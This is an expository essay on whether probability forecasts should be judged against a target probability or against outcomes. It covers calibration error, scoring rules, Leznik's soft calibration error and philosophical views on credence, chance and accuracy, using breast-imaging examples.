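# Judging probability forecasts against the right probability or against what happened

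## Forecasts, outcomes and the probability behind them

A probability forecast states how likely an event is as a number between 0 and 1, usually spoken as a percentage. Meteorologists issue them for rain, bookmakers for football matches, doctors for diseases, and machine-learning models for almost any yes-or-no question. These forecasts are harder to judge than flat predictions. A prediction of rain is wrong if the day stays dry, but if the forecast was a 70% chance of rain, it is unclear whether anything was wrong with it. Statisticians and philosophers disagree about whether to compare a forecast with the probability the forecaster ought to have stated or with what happened.

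Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, illustrates the problem with a medical case. A radiologist considers a scan and the patient's history, and reports being 70% confident that the growth is malignant. If the biopsy comes back negative, what does that show about the 70%?

A single negative biopsy gives a little evidence about which forecast was right. If the right probability of a positive result was 70%, a negative result had a probability of 30%, so it is not surprising. If the right probability was 95%, a negative result had a probability of only 5%, so the biopsy favours 70% over 95% by six to one. But it also favours 20% over 70%, by 80 to 30. The only forecast it rules out is 100%.

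Radiologists work with bands of probability. BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's scheme for reporting breast scans, has a subcategory called 4C for findings with a chance of malignancy above 50% and below 95%. Almeida, Bitencourt and colleagues (2023), in *Are we ready to stratify BI-RADS 4 lesions*, traced 114 MRI findings that radiologists had placed in 4C. They found that 88 (77.2%) were malignant and 26 were benign. The 26 benign findings are not necessarily mistakes, since a chance of malignancy below 95% leaves room for benign results. We also can't tell from the 77.2% whether a given patient's probability was 77%, 55% or 94%.

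### Notation

Write *y* for the outcome, or realisation: 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Write *x* for the information available to the forecaster, here the scan and the history, and *q* for the number the forecaster states. The conditional probability *p\*(x)* is the probability of the event given that information:

$$p^*(x) = P(Y=1 \mid X=x).$$

Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of recent theory, take *p\** as the ground truth for prediction but point out that nobody sees its values, only the outcomes it governs. Each patient has one true diagnosis, and a second biopsy of the same growth is not a second draw from *p\**. The value of *p\** also depends on *x*, the information available to the forecaster. A genetic test may therefore change the right probability for a patient even though nothing in the patient's body has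 changed.

A target probability is the number an evaluator treats as the one the forecaster should have reported, often *p\*(x)* or a guess at it. In machine learning, labels are the answers used to train or test a model. A hard label is a class, 0 or 1, and a soft label is a probability such as 0.70. Thresholded labels, made by rounding a probability to 0 or 1, cause a good deal of confusion. They are hard labels, but they are not random draws from the underlying probability. Rounding gives a 1 to every scan whose probability is 0.70, whereas biopsies would give a 0 to about three in ten of them.

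### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match frequencies. For example, the event occurs in 70% of the cases given a forecast of 70%. In symbols, the average of *Y* over cases with forecast *v* equals *v*, for every *v* the forecaster uses.

The usual measure of departure from this ideal is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts *n* forecasts into bins of similar value, takes the gap in each bin between the mean forecast and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

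$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar q_b - \bar y_b\bigr|.$$

Here *n_b* is the number of cases in bin *b*, *q̄_b* is their mean forecast, and *ȳ_b* is the fraction in which the event occurred. Leznik's soft calibration error (SMECE) replaces the observed frequency in ECE with the mean target probability. Medical researchers already use ECE. For example, *Independent evaluation of machine learning and deep learning models* applies it, with ten bins of equal width, to the probabilities of malignancy predicted by breast cancer classifiers.

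Two bins are enough to see it work. In the data of Almeida and colleagues, 56 of 136 findings in the middle subcategory, 4B, were malignant (41.2%), alongside the 88 of 114 in 4C. Imagine a radiologist who says 30% for every 4B finding and 70% for every 4C finding. The gaps are 11.2 and 7.2 percentage points, and the weighted average is

$$\tfrac{136}{250}(0.112) + \tfrac{114}{250}(0.072) \approx 0.094.$$

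This imaginary radiologist is off by about nine points on average, in both bins on the low side.

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, defines calibration on any set of cases as equality between the sum of the forecasts and the number of events. The imaginary forecasts add up to 120.6 cancers, and the true count was 144. On this view, calibration means predicting how many events will occur, without predicting which. A hospital planning surgical capacity may want only that total, but a patient wants to know about one growth.

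A perfectly calibrated forecaster can give the wrong probability in every case. Suppose a forecaster tells a group of patients that each has a 70% chance of cancer, when the conditional probability is 50% for half of them and 90% for the other half. The forecast is calibrated because 70% of the group will have cancer, but it is wrong for every patient. Gopalan and Hu note that one calibrated forecaster may give a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and another 30%, because each averages over a different collection of days.

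The extreme case is a forecaster who always states the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. Of the 419 suspicious findings that Almeida and colleagues examined, including those in the low-suspicion subcategory 4A, 168 were malignant. Someone who gave a probability of 40.1% for every finding, without looking at the scans, would have had an ECE of zero on that sample. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, conclude that a calibrated system can be useless. They would keep calibration measures as a diagnostic tool for developers and compare systems by other means.

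### Scoring rules

Those other means are scoring rules, which assign each forecast a number once the outcome is known. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat scores as penalties, so lower is better. They call a rule proper if a forecaster who believes the probability is *p* minimizes the expected penalty by reporting *p*. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a larger expected penalty.

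The Brier score is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, (*q* − *y*)². With a negative biopsy, the 70% forecast scores 0.49; a 95% forecast would have scored about 0.90. With a positive biopsy the two would have scored 0.09 and 0.0025, and the bolder forecast would have looked better. To see that the rule is strictly proper, write out the expected score when the event has probability *p*:

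$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2.$$

The derivative of the expected score with respect to *q* is 2(*q* − *p*), which is negative below *p* and positive above it, so the only minimum is at *q* = *p*. When the true probability is 0.70, the honest forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, and the 95% forecast has an expected score of 0.2725.

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. For the negative biopsy, the forecaster who gave that result a 30% probability has a loss of −ln 0.30, about 1.20. The forecaster who gave a positive result 95% has a loss of about 3.00, and one who gave it 100% would have an infinite loss. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares this last forecaster to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong result and is out of the game.

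Log loss leads to the standard measure of distance between a forecast and a known probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra log loss a forecaster should expect from using *q* when the probability is *p*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The Brier score and log loss need only the forecast and the outcome. KL divergence compares the forecast *q* with a target probability *p*, so an evaluator must have *p* before using it. For *p* = 0.70 and *q* = 0.95, the KL divergence is about 0.32.

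Scoring rules can distinguish between forecasters who have the same ECE. The table below shows the scores of three imaginary forecasters on the 419 findings, all made with the benefit of hindsight. The second forecaster gives each finding the malignancy rate of its subcategory, which is 14.2% for 4A, 41.2% for 4B and 77.2% for 4C.

| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| States 40.1% for every finding | 0 | 0.240 | 0.673 |
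| States the rate of the finding's subcategory | 0 | 0.176 | 0.531 |
| States 100% for each cancer and 0% for the rest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three are perfectly calibrated. If the subcategory were the only information available and the three rates were the exact conditional probabilities, the base-rate forecaster's KL divergence would be the gap in log loss between the first two rows, about 0.14. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the divergence of a forecaster who always states the base rate equals the mutual information between the evidence and the outcome, which measures how much the forecaster could have learned from the evidence.

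### What people call the right probability

None of this settles where *p* comes from. People use "the right probability" to mean at least four things, some of which can be known better than others.

A Bayesian posterior is the probability that Bayes' rule yields from a prior, a model and the evidence. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the evidence is among people with the disease than among people without it. For example, an invented scan finding with a likelihood ratio of 21 would raise a prior of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to a posterior of 70% (odds of 21 to 9), but would raise a prior of 0.2% to only 4%. Both priors come from *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, a survey of 414 physicians in which the median estimate of the probability of breast cancer before any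 test was 10%, where the evidence supported 0.2%. A physician who starts from 10% can therefore apply Bayes' rule correctly and still reach a posterior that is much too high.

The malignancy rate for the 114 findings in 4C is 77.2%, an exact figure obtained by counting. The probability for the next patient in 4C can only be estimated from it, with a 95% confidence interval from 68.4% to 84.5%, and even that interval assumes a similar clinic. *Refining the assessment of BI-RADS 4 lesions on breast magnetic resonance imaging* cites a meta-analysis of 18 articles in which the risk for 4C ranged from 58.0% to 95.2%. Most populations also combine groups with different rates. The 40.1% rate for all 419 findings, for example, combines groups with rates of 14.2%, 41.2% and 77.2%. Every patient belongs to many such groups, and each group may have a different rate, so it is unclear which rate to use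 for the patient. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) accepts the consequence that data can measure the average probability over a large enough group, and can thereby refute a model, but cannot measure the probability of an individual.

An objective chance, if there is such a thing, is a fact about the world that doesn't depend on anyone's evidence. Coins and dice are the usual examples. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) surveys what a single person's risk could mean and finds little guidance on how to assess a chance except by going back to frequencies. Höltgen doubts that even casino odds are objective in this sense, since they depend on treating the device as symmetrical and ignoring everything else about the throw. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a machine that predicted roulette results better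 than the symmetrical odds allow.

A probability can also be an opinion. The radiologist's 70% is a credence, a person's degree of belief. Evaluators also use as targets the share of annotators who chose a label, or the output of a large model whose answers are used to train a smaller one. They can read these numbers off exactly, but the numbers are still estimates made by people or models, and the physicians' 10% shows how far an expert estimate can lie from the evidence.

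As Ferrer and Ramos stress, *p\*(x)* itself can be inspected only in simulation. A hospital, for example, cannot compute it for a scan. Dai and colleagues build artificial worlds in which hidden factors determine the outcome and a written memo reveals only some of them. They calculate the exact probability of an outcome by adding up the probabilities of the hidden states that fit the memo. For one imaginary manuscript under peer review, the probability of acceptance is 0.860.

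### Two answers about the biopsy

Leznik answers the opening question by judging the forecast against the posterior, not the biopsy result. If the posterior given the scan was 70%, the radiologist was right whatever the pathologist finds, though the biopsy still determines the treatment. Dawid instead compares forecasts with outcomes. A single negative biopsy is almost no evidence about a forecast, but a long series of forecasts should agree with the series of outcomes, and forecasters whose numbers don't agree are discredited. Applying this test doesn't require believing that true probabilities exist.

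The two sides disagree about whether scoring against outcomes is biased or only noisy. Leznik argues that it can systematically rank an overconfident model above one that states the posterior. The theory of proper scoring rules implies that no other forecast scores better on average than the right probability when outcomes are drawn from that probability. The two sides also disagree about how much the noise matters, since it can cause problems even if it is harmless on average. MacKay asks how long a forecasting contest must run before the winner is likely to be the best forecaster and not a lucky one.

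People also disagree, more fundamentally, about whether there is one right probability at all. A radiologist with the scan and a colleague who also has the genetic test may each state the correct probability given their own evidence and still differ, so it is unclear whose number should be the target. Testing forecasts against outcomes has a different weakness, because a forecaster may be able to pass without knowledge. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, recall a theorem published by Foster and Vohra in 1998, which shows that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can follow a procedure that guarantees calibrated forecasts, whatever the weather does.

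## The case for a posterior as the target

The biopsy settles what the growth was, but it can't settle how confident the radiologist should have been after looking at the scan and the history, because the radiologist didn't have the result. Leznik judges the radiologist's 70% against the confidence that the scan and history justified, because he regards the posterior as "the complete rational answer given the evidence".

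Suppose two patients have identical scans and histories, but one has a malignant growth and the other a benign one. A radiologist tells each of them that the probability of malignancy is 70%. Judged against the outcomes, the two forecasts have Brier scores of 0.09 and 0.49, although the radiologist reasoned the same way from the same evidence. The scores differ because of a difference between the growths that the evidence didn't show. Judged against a posterior of 70%, both forecasts are exactly right.

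Statisticians named this target long before Leznik wrote. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) calls a forecast ideal, relative to a body of information, if it equals the conditional distribution of the outcome given that information. For a yes-or-no event, the ideal forecast is *p\*(x)*, and the definition doesn't involve belief or Bayes' rule. Medical statisticians also use this target in simulations. *Developing prediction models to estimate the risk of two survival outcomes* simulated patients from a known process and compared the predicted risks with the true risks rather than the patients' outcomes, because this measures calibration more accurately.

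Outcome scores also don't show how close a forecast is to the posterior. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give the example of a classifier with a Brier score of 0.15. Its probabilities may be the exact posteriors in a problem that is hard to predict, or poor estimates in a problem where a better model would make almost no errors. An evaluator who had the posteriors could tell the two cases apart.

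### Deriving the posterior

Leznik gets an exact posterior by inventing a problem simple enough for Bayes' rule to solve. In terms of the radiologist, suppose each growth yields a single measurement *x*, and half of all growths are malignant. Among benign growths (*Y* = 0), *x* follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean −μ. Among malignant growths (*Y* = 1) the mean is +μ. Both curves have the same variance, σ². Write *f*₀(*x*) and *f*₁(*x*) for the heights of the two curves at *x*. With equal priors, Bayes' rule gives

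$$P(Y=1 \mid x) = \frac{f_1(x)}{f_1(x)+f_0(x)} = \frac{1}{1+f_0(x)/f_1(x)}.$$

Each height is a constant times an exponential. The constants are equal because the variances are, so they cancel in the ratio:

$$\frac{f_0(x)}{f_1(x)} = \exp\left(-\frac{(x+\mu)^2-(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Expanding the squares removes the *x*² and μ² terms and leaves 4μ*x* in the numerator. The ratio is therefore exp(−2μ*x*/σ²), and the posterior is

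$$P(Y=1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-kx}} = \sigma(kx), \qquad k = \frac{2\mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

The σ in σ(*kx*) is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. It is unrelated to the σ in the variance, σ².

If μ = 1 and σ² = 1, then *k* = 2. At a measurement of *x* = 0.42, the malignant curve has height 0.337 and the benign curve 0.146, so this measurement is about 2.3 times as common among malignant growths as among benign ones. The posterior is 0.337/(0.337 + 0.146), or 0.70, which is also σ(0.84). In this artificial clinic, a radiologist who sees 0.42 should give a 70% probability of malignancy.

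Leznik calls *k* the signal-to-noise ratio. It is large when the two means are far apart or the curves are narrow, so most measurements leave little doubt. With *k* = 10, the same measurement of 0.42 would justify a probability of 99%, and with *k* = 0.5, only 55%.

The posterior is only as accurate as the assumptions behind it. If 10% of growths were malignant instead of half, the measurement of 0.42 would give a posterior of 20%. If the two variances differed, the *x*² terms would no longer cancel, and the probability of cancer could rise with *x* and then fall. Leznik can be sure of σ(*kx*) because he chose the prior and both curves himself. A hospital would have to estimate them from past patients, and its posterior would be *p\*(x)* only if those estimates were right.

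### Soft calibration error

Leznik's measure, SMECE, uses these posteriors as soft labels. The evaluator sorts the forecasts into bins exactly as for ECE. In each bin, the mean soft label *p̄_b* takes the place of the observed frequency:

$$\mathrm{SMECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar q_b - \bar p_b\bigr|.$$

(The similarly named measure that Błasiok and Nakkiran (2023), in *Smooth ECE*, propose is something else. They smooth the observed outcomes to avoid the sudden jumps that bins create, and they do not use soft labels.)

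A model that reports the posterior has a SMECE of exactly zero. Its forecast for each case equals the label for that case, so the mean forecast equals the mean label in every bin, however the evaluator draws the bins. This holds for any number of scans, because *x* determines both the forecast and the label.

ECE doesn't have this property. If 100 patients each have a 70% chance of cancer, the fraction who have it will differ from 70% by 3.7 percentage points on average. ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's difference, so the differences don't cancel across bins. As Dai and colleagues point out, sampling noise can therefore give a perfectly calibrated forecaster a positive error. With 10,000 patients, the average difference shrinks to about 0.4 points.

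SMECE and ECE are the same when every label is 0 or 1, as in ordinary outcome data. The mean label *p̄_b* is then the fraction of ones, which is the observed frequency used in ECE.

Forecasts that match the labels exactly get an SMECE of zero, even when the labels are bad. Suppose a radiologist assumes that half of all growths are malignant, in a clinic where only 10% are. For a measurement of 0.42, this radiologist says 70% when the right answer is 20%. If whoever computed the labels made the same assumption, the radiologist's SMECE is still zero. Leznik denies that the zero is a tautology, because a model that has learned the labels should count as perfectly calibrated by the standard of those labels. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the labels are a good standard.

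### Matching on average and matching case by case

SMECE also inherits a weakness from ECE, because both compare averages. For example, when *k* = 2, four scans with measurements of −1.2, −0.42, 0.42 and 1.2 have posteriors of 8%, 30%, 70% and 92%. The table compares three imaginary forecasters on these scans, using ten equal-width bins. The overconfident one has the right formula but believes that *k* is 6.

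| Forecaster | Forecasts | SMECE | Mean squared distance from posterior | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the posterior | 8%, 30%, 70%, 92% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always says 50% | 50% for all four | 0 | 0.107 | 0.244 |
| Overconfident | 0.1%, 7%, 93%, 99.9% | 0.155 | 0.029 | 0.269 |

SMECE gives the forecaster who ignores the scans a perfect score, because all four of that forecaster's cases fall in one bin, where the mean posterior is 50%. The overconfident forecaster ranks last, even though that forecaster can tell the scans apart.

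Squared distance ranks the overconfident forecaster well ahead of the one who always says 50%. KL divergence ranks the 50% forecaster slightly ahead, because it heavily penalizes forecasts close to certainty. So two reasonable distances can rank two wrong forecasters differently. But both are zero only when every forecast equals its posterior, which isn't true of SMECE.

None of the five models in Leznik's simulation is a base-rate forecaster, so the problem doesn't show up there. With *k* = 2 and 5,000 cases, his overconfident model has a SMECE of 0.076. A model that always forecast 50% would have scored around 0.005.

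In a sense, the forecaster who always says 50% hasn't made a mistake. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) compares a forecaster who knows the mean of the distribution that produces the outcome with one who knows only how outcomes are spread overall. Each is ideal given what that forecaster knows, and both are calibrated. Likewise, someone without the scans should say 50%. We can call that forecast wrong only if we specify that the target is the posterior given the scan.

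The squared distance splits into two parts, which shows what SMECE misses. Write *c* for the average posterior among all the cases that receive the same forecast *q*. Then

$$E\bigl[(q-p^*)^2\bigr] = E\bigl[(q-c)^2\bigr] + E\bigl[(p^*-c)^2\bigr].$$

The cross term vanishes because *q* − *c* is the same for every case in such a group, while *p\** − *c* averages to zero. The first term on the right is miscalibration. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the second term the grouping loss, since it comes from giving one forecast to cases with different posteriors. For the forecaster who always says 50%, the whole 0.107 is grouping loss. For the patients who were all told 70%, though half had a 50% chance of cancer and half a 90% chance, the grouping loss is 0.04.

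Perez-Lebel and colleagues use outcomes to estimate part of this loss. They take the cases that received the same forecast, divide them by other features, and compare how often the event occurred in each part. If the event occurred in 60% of one half and 80% of the other, a forecast of 70% for everyone has a grouping loss of at least 0.01. The method gives only a lower bound, because posteriors may also vary within each half. They used it to detect grouping loss in widely used image and language models, notably on data unlike their training data.

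Medical statisticians mostly don't try to match the target case by case. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, distinguish four levels of calibration. The lowest requires only that the average predicted risk equal the overall event rate. The highest, strong calibration, requires the predicted risk to be right for every combination of predictor values. They call this utopic and advise against aiming for it. Even the level below, calibration in the ordinary sense, takes a lot of data to check, and they cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it.

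This is sensible advice for people who have only outcomes. It matters less to an evaluator who already has a posterior for every case, which SMECE requires. They could compute the squared distance or the KL divergence from the same numbers. Dai and colleagues show that a small KL divergence guarantees a small calibration error in every group and bin, weighted by size. The reverse doesn't hold, as the forecaster who always says 50% shows. SMECE is still useful for finding out whether a model's forecasts run too high or too low on average, and in which range, but it doesn't measure how close they are to the posterior.

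### Labels that are not Bayesian posteriors

Leznik insists that nobody has to be a Bayesian to accept his case. If 70% of the people with a certain profile have a disease, then 70% is a property of that population and not anyone's degree of belief, yet it is still a probability and can still serve as a soft label. (Höltgen would object that even this figure depends on a model, since someone had to choose which features make up the profile.)

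He extends the case to experts' ratings, annotators' votes and knowledge distillation, which trains a small "student" model on the probabilities of a larger "teacher". *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about annotators. In its toy example, three standard methods of correcting a model's confidence were fitted to the annotators' majority vote. They reduced the error measured against that vote but increased the error against the full spread of answers.

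Leznik treats the label's source as secondary and requires only that the label be a probability. This makes SMECE widely applicable, but it also weakens the argument for it. The original reason for judging the radiologist against the posterior was that someone with that scan ought to believe it. That reason doesn't apply to a teacher model's output unless the teacher is right. A student with a SMECE of zero agrees with its teacher on average, which may be all the engineers want.

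Leznik's last extension, to imprecise probabilities, is the hardest to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes this approach as representing belief with a set of probability functions instead of a single one. A forecaster might say that the chance of rain is somewhere between 50% and 70%. Leznik suggests that a soft label may summarise such a set. But if the summary is the midpoint, this forecaster gets the same label as one who is sure that the chance is exactly 60%, so the label loses the distinction that the set was used to represent.

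Scoring the whole set is difficult. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, observed that the theory for evaluating such forecasts was still lacking, and set out to extend scoring rules and calibration to them. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, recovered earlier results showing that no strictly proper score exists for sets when the forecaster knows nothing about how others will use the forecast. They proposed that the decision-maker choose at random between rules for reducing the set to a decision, such as averaging or preparing for the worst case, and tell the forecaster only the odds of each rule. SMECE has no such procedure. It can score a single number extracted from the set, but a different way of extracting that number would give a different score.

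### The claim that ECE is structurally wrong

The case so far allows using both measures. Leznik recommends ECE to check whether forecasts match frequencies when the labels are outcomes, and SMECE when the labels are probabilities.

Leznik also makes the stronger claim that using ECE with probabilistic labels is a category error. To compute ECE, an evaluator has to replace a label such as 0.70 with a 0 or a 1. He argues that the resulting error is structural rather than noise, so a larger sample only makes ECE converge on the wrong value. His proof assumes that the evaluator rounds the label, but a biopsy result is not a rounded probability.

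## Philosophers on whether a credence answers to truth, chance or evidence

Philosophers have their own version of the biopsy dispute, about what makes a credence good. Some say it should be close to the truth, so they would judge the radiologist's 70% by its distance from 100% if the growth was malignant, or from 0% if it was benign. Others compare the credence with the objective chance of the event, or with how strongly the evidence supports it. These standards often lead to the same number, so the debate relies on rather artificial examples about coins and basketball.

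### Closeness to the truth

Veritism is the view that, practical uses aside, only accuracy makes a credence valuable. Pettigrew (2018) makes this view precise in *Précis of Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, which summarises and defends his 2016 book. On his account, a credence is better the closer it is to the ideal, which is 100% for a true proposition and 0% for a false one. He measures distance from this ideal by squared difference, so his measure of inaccuracy for a single proposition is the Brier score.

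Veritists need a way to criticise credences without knowing how things will turn out, and James Joyce supplied one in 1998. Suppose someone has a credence of 60% that it will rain and 60% that it won't. Whether or not it rains, the two squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36, for a total of 0.52. With 50% in each proposition, the total would be 0.50 in either case. The second pair dominates the first, meaning that it is closer to the truth in every possible case, and on Joyce's argument the first pair is therefore irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the general theorem. For any credences that violate the axioms of probability, there are others that obey the axioms and are closer to the truth in every case. No credences dominate those that already obey the axioms.

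This doesn't help with the radiologist. Credences of 70% in malignant and 30% in benign obey the axioms, but so do 20% and 80%, or 95% and 5%.

### When someone knows the chance

In *Chance, Credence and Circles*, Cariani (2016) describes a basketball player, Diana, who is about to attempt a three-point shot. Steph is certain that the shot has a 0.4 chance of going in, but his credence that it will go in is 0.9. Suppose that he is right about the chance. The table compares the squared error of his credence with that of a credence of 0.4.

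| Credence | Score if the shot goes in | Score if it misses | Expected score at a chance of 0.4 | Squared distance from the chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0 |

Something is wrong with Steph's credence, but Joyce's argument can't show what it is. Steph has credence 0.9 that the shot will go in and 0.1 that it will miss, which obeys the probability axioms. If the shot goes in, 0.9 is also much closer to the truth than 0.4 would have been.

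The rule that Steph breaks comes from Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, a paper of 1980. Lewis called it the Principal Principle because it seemed to him to capture everything we know about chance. Let *A* be an event, *X* the proposition that its chance at a given time is *x*, and *E* any admissible evidence compatible with *X*. Then any reasonable initial credence function *C* satisfies

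$$C(A \mid X \,\&\, E) = x.$$

In plain words, if you are sure that the chance is 40%, your credence should be 40%.

Lewis led up to the principle with a questionnaire about a coin that someone will toss at noon. If you are sure that the coin is fair, your credence in heads should be 50%. Suppose you also learn that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. That might well make you doubt that it is fair, but if you remain certain, your credence should stay at 50%, because the earlier tosses are relevant to this one only through what they show about the chance. Someone unsure of the chance should average the possible chances, weighted by their credence in each. In Lewis's example, a person who gives 27% credence to a chance of 50%, 22% to a chance of 35%, and 51% to a chance of 80% should have 62% credence in heads.

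The word "admissible" allows an exception. Suppose it is now afternoon, and a fairly reliable witness tells you that the coin fell heads. You are still sure that the chance just before noon was 50%, but your credence in heads should now be close to 100%. Ismael (2015), in *In Defense of IP*, describes this exception as "barring magical information from the future". Anyone who scores a forecast has this kind of information. An evaluator who saw Diana's shot go in should no longer have a credence of 0.4 that it did, but it doesn't follow that Steph should have had a higher credence beforehand.

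Chances also change with time. Lewis imagines someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every branch. The chance of reaching the centre by noon might be 42% at the start, 26% at 11:30 after some bad turns, and 78% at 11:45. The walker arrives at 11:49, and from then on the chance is 100%. A forecast made at 11:00 can be compared only with the chance at 11:00.

### Closeness to the chance

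If credences should follow known chances, perhaps the chance is the right target for a credence. Cariani traces this idea to Alan Hájek's unpublished manuscript "A Puzzle About Degree of Belief". Hájek and Lin (2017) point out in *A Tale of Two Epistemologies?* that a credence of 0.7 in rain, unlike a belief that it will rain, can't be simply true. It can only be more or less accurate. But if the target is the chance, a credence of 0.7 can be exactly right, because the chance may be 0.7. Philosophers then say that the chance vindicates the credence.

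Pettigrew (2012), in *Accuracy, Chance, and the Principal Principle*, built an argument on this idea by replacing Joyce's truth values with chances. Suppose Steph knows only that the chance of Diana's shot going in is either 40% or 80%, and he gives each possibility a credence of 50%. By the Principal Principle, his credence that the shot will go in should be the average, 60%, but it is 70%.

If the chance is 0.4, the ideal credences are 100% that the chance is 0.4 and 40% in the shot. If the chance is 0.8, they are 0% and 80%. Steph's credences are 50% and 70%, so his total squared distance from the ideal is 0.34 in the first case and 0.26 in the second. Credences of 47% and 61.2% satisfy the principle, and their total squared distances are about 0.326 and 0.256, so they are closer to the ideal whichever chance is the real one.

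We can see why this always works by plotting the credence that the chance is 0.4 on one axis and the credence in the shot on the other. Each ideal is a point, and the pairs that satisfy the Principal Principle lie on the straight line between the two. For any point off the line, some point on it is closer to both ends. From a point on the line, moving closer to one end means moving farther from the other. When Steph is certain that the chance is 0.4, only one ideal remains, and a credence of 0.4 in the shot is closer to it than any other.

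This standard removes luck from the assessment, which is what Leznik wanted for the radiologist. But it doesn't support his verdict on the biopsy. The growth was already malignant or benign when the radiologist looked at the scan, just as the walker was already at the centre at 11:49. On Lewis's account, the chance of malignancy was therefore 100% or 0%, so scoring the 70% against that chance gives the same result as scoring it against the biopsy. The chance standard differs from the truth standard only for events that are still undecided, such as tomorrow's rain. Anyone who denies that individual risks exist, as Dawid does, can't use the chance standard even for those events.

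### Why Pettigrew returned to truth

Pettigrew soon gave up the chance standard. In *A New Epistemic Utility Argument for the Principal Principle*, Pettigrew (2013) goes back to measuring credences by their closeness to the truth and calls the resulting argument superior. Cariani reports that Pettigrew's reason, given in the 2016 book, is that on virtually every theory of chance, the chances are "information-losing summaries of the truths". Someone who cares about truth has no obvious reason to aim at a summary of it.

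In one family of theories, chance is literally a summary of what happens. *Making Fit Fit* (Hicks, 2016) explains Lewis's later account, on which the laws and chances of a world belong to the system of statements that best combines simplicity, strength and fit with what happens there. If coins land heads with a frequency of 0.4999999 over the world's whole history, the best system may give heads a chance of 0.5, because 0.5 is simpler. Someone who thinks of chance as a tendency of the coin itself would not call it a summary. But even on that view, knowing that Diana's shot had a chance of 0.4 doesn't tell you whether it went in. A veritist who could learn either the chance or the outcome would choose the outcome.

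Pettigrew's new argument still judges credences against the truth, but adds a rule of rational choice called Chance Dominance, under which an option is irrational if some alternative has a higher expected value under every chance that might be the real one. His example is a bet that costs £1 and pays £2 if a coin lands heads. You don't know the chance of heads, but you know it is at least 60%. The expected payout is at least £1.20, so you should buy the bet.

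Applied to credences, the rule condemns Steph. At a chance of 0.4, his credence has an expected score of 0.49, and a credence of 0.4 has an expected score of 0.24. The difference is 0.25, the same as the squared distance between his credence and the chance. This is no coincidence, because for any credence *q* and chance *p*,

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The left side is the expected score. The last term, 0.24 here, doesn't depend on the credence. So if one credence is closer than another to every possible chance, it also has the better expected score under every possible chance. With squared error, the 2012 and 2013 arguments therefore rule out the same credences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the 2013 argument also works for any other continuous strictly proper score.

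The arguments still lead to different judgments if the shot goes in. The chance standard ranks a credence of 0.4 above one of 0.9. Pettigrew's later view is that 0.9 was the more accurate credence, but that Steph was irrational to have it.

Taking chances to be summaries creates a problem for the Principal Principle. Hicks considers a coin that will be tossed exactly 400 times and has a 0.5 chance of heads. The chance of 400 heads is then about 4 × 10⁻¹²¹, which is tiny but not zero. Yet if all 400 tosses landed heads, 0.5 would be a bad summary of them, so it wouldn't have been the chance. Someone certain that the chance is 0.5 should therefore give 400 heads a credence of zero, contrary to the principle. Lewis and others responded by replacing it with the New Principle, under which credences should match the chances conditional on those being the chances. For ordinary forecasts, the two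 principles give practically the same numbers.

### The charge of circularity

Joyce objected that the new argument is circular. He thinks we should follow Chance Dominance only because our credences should match the chances and we should maximise expected value as calculated from our credences. If so, the reasons for accepting Chance Dominance already include the Principal Principle, which the argument is meant to prove.

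In reply, Pettigrew treats Chance Dominance as the more basic of the two. It applies to people whose credences are incoherent or imprecise, and even to people with none, such as a gambler who knows only that a coin favours heads. He also notes that one could make the same complaint about ordinary dominance, since it follows from maximising expected value with coherent credences. Few people think this spoils Joyce's own argument.

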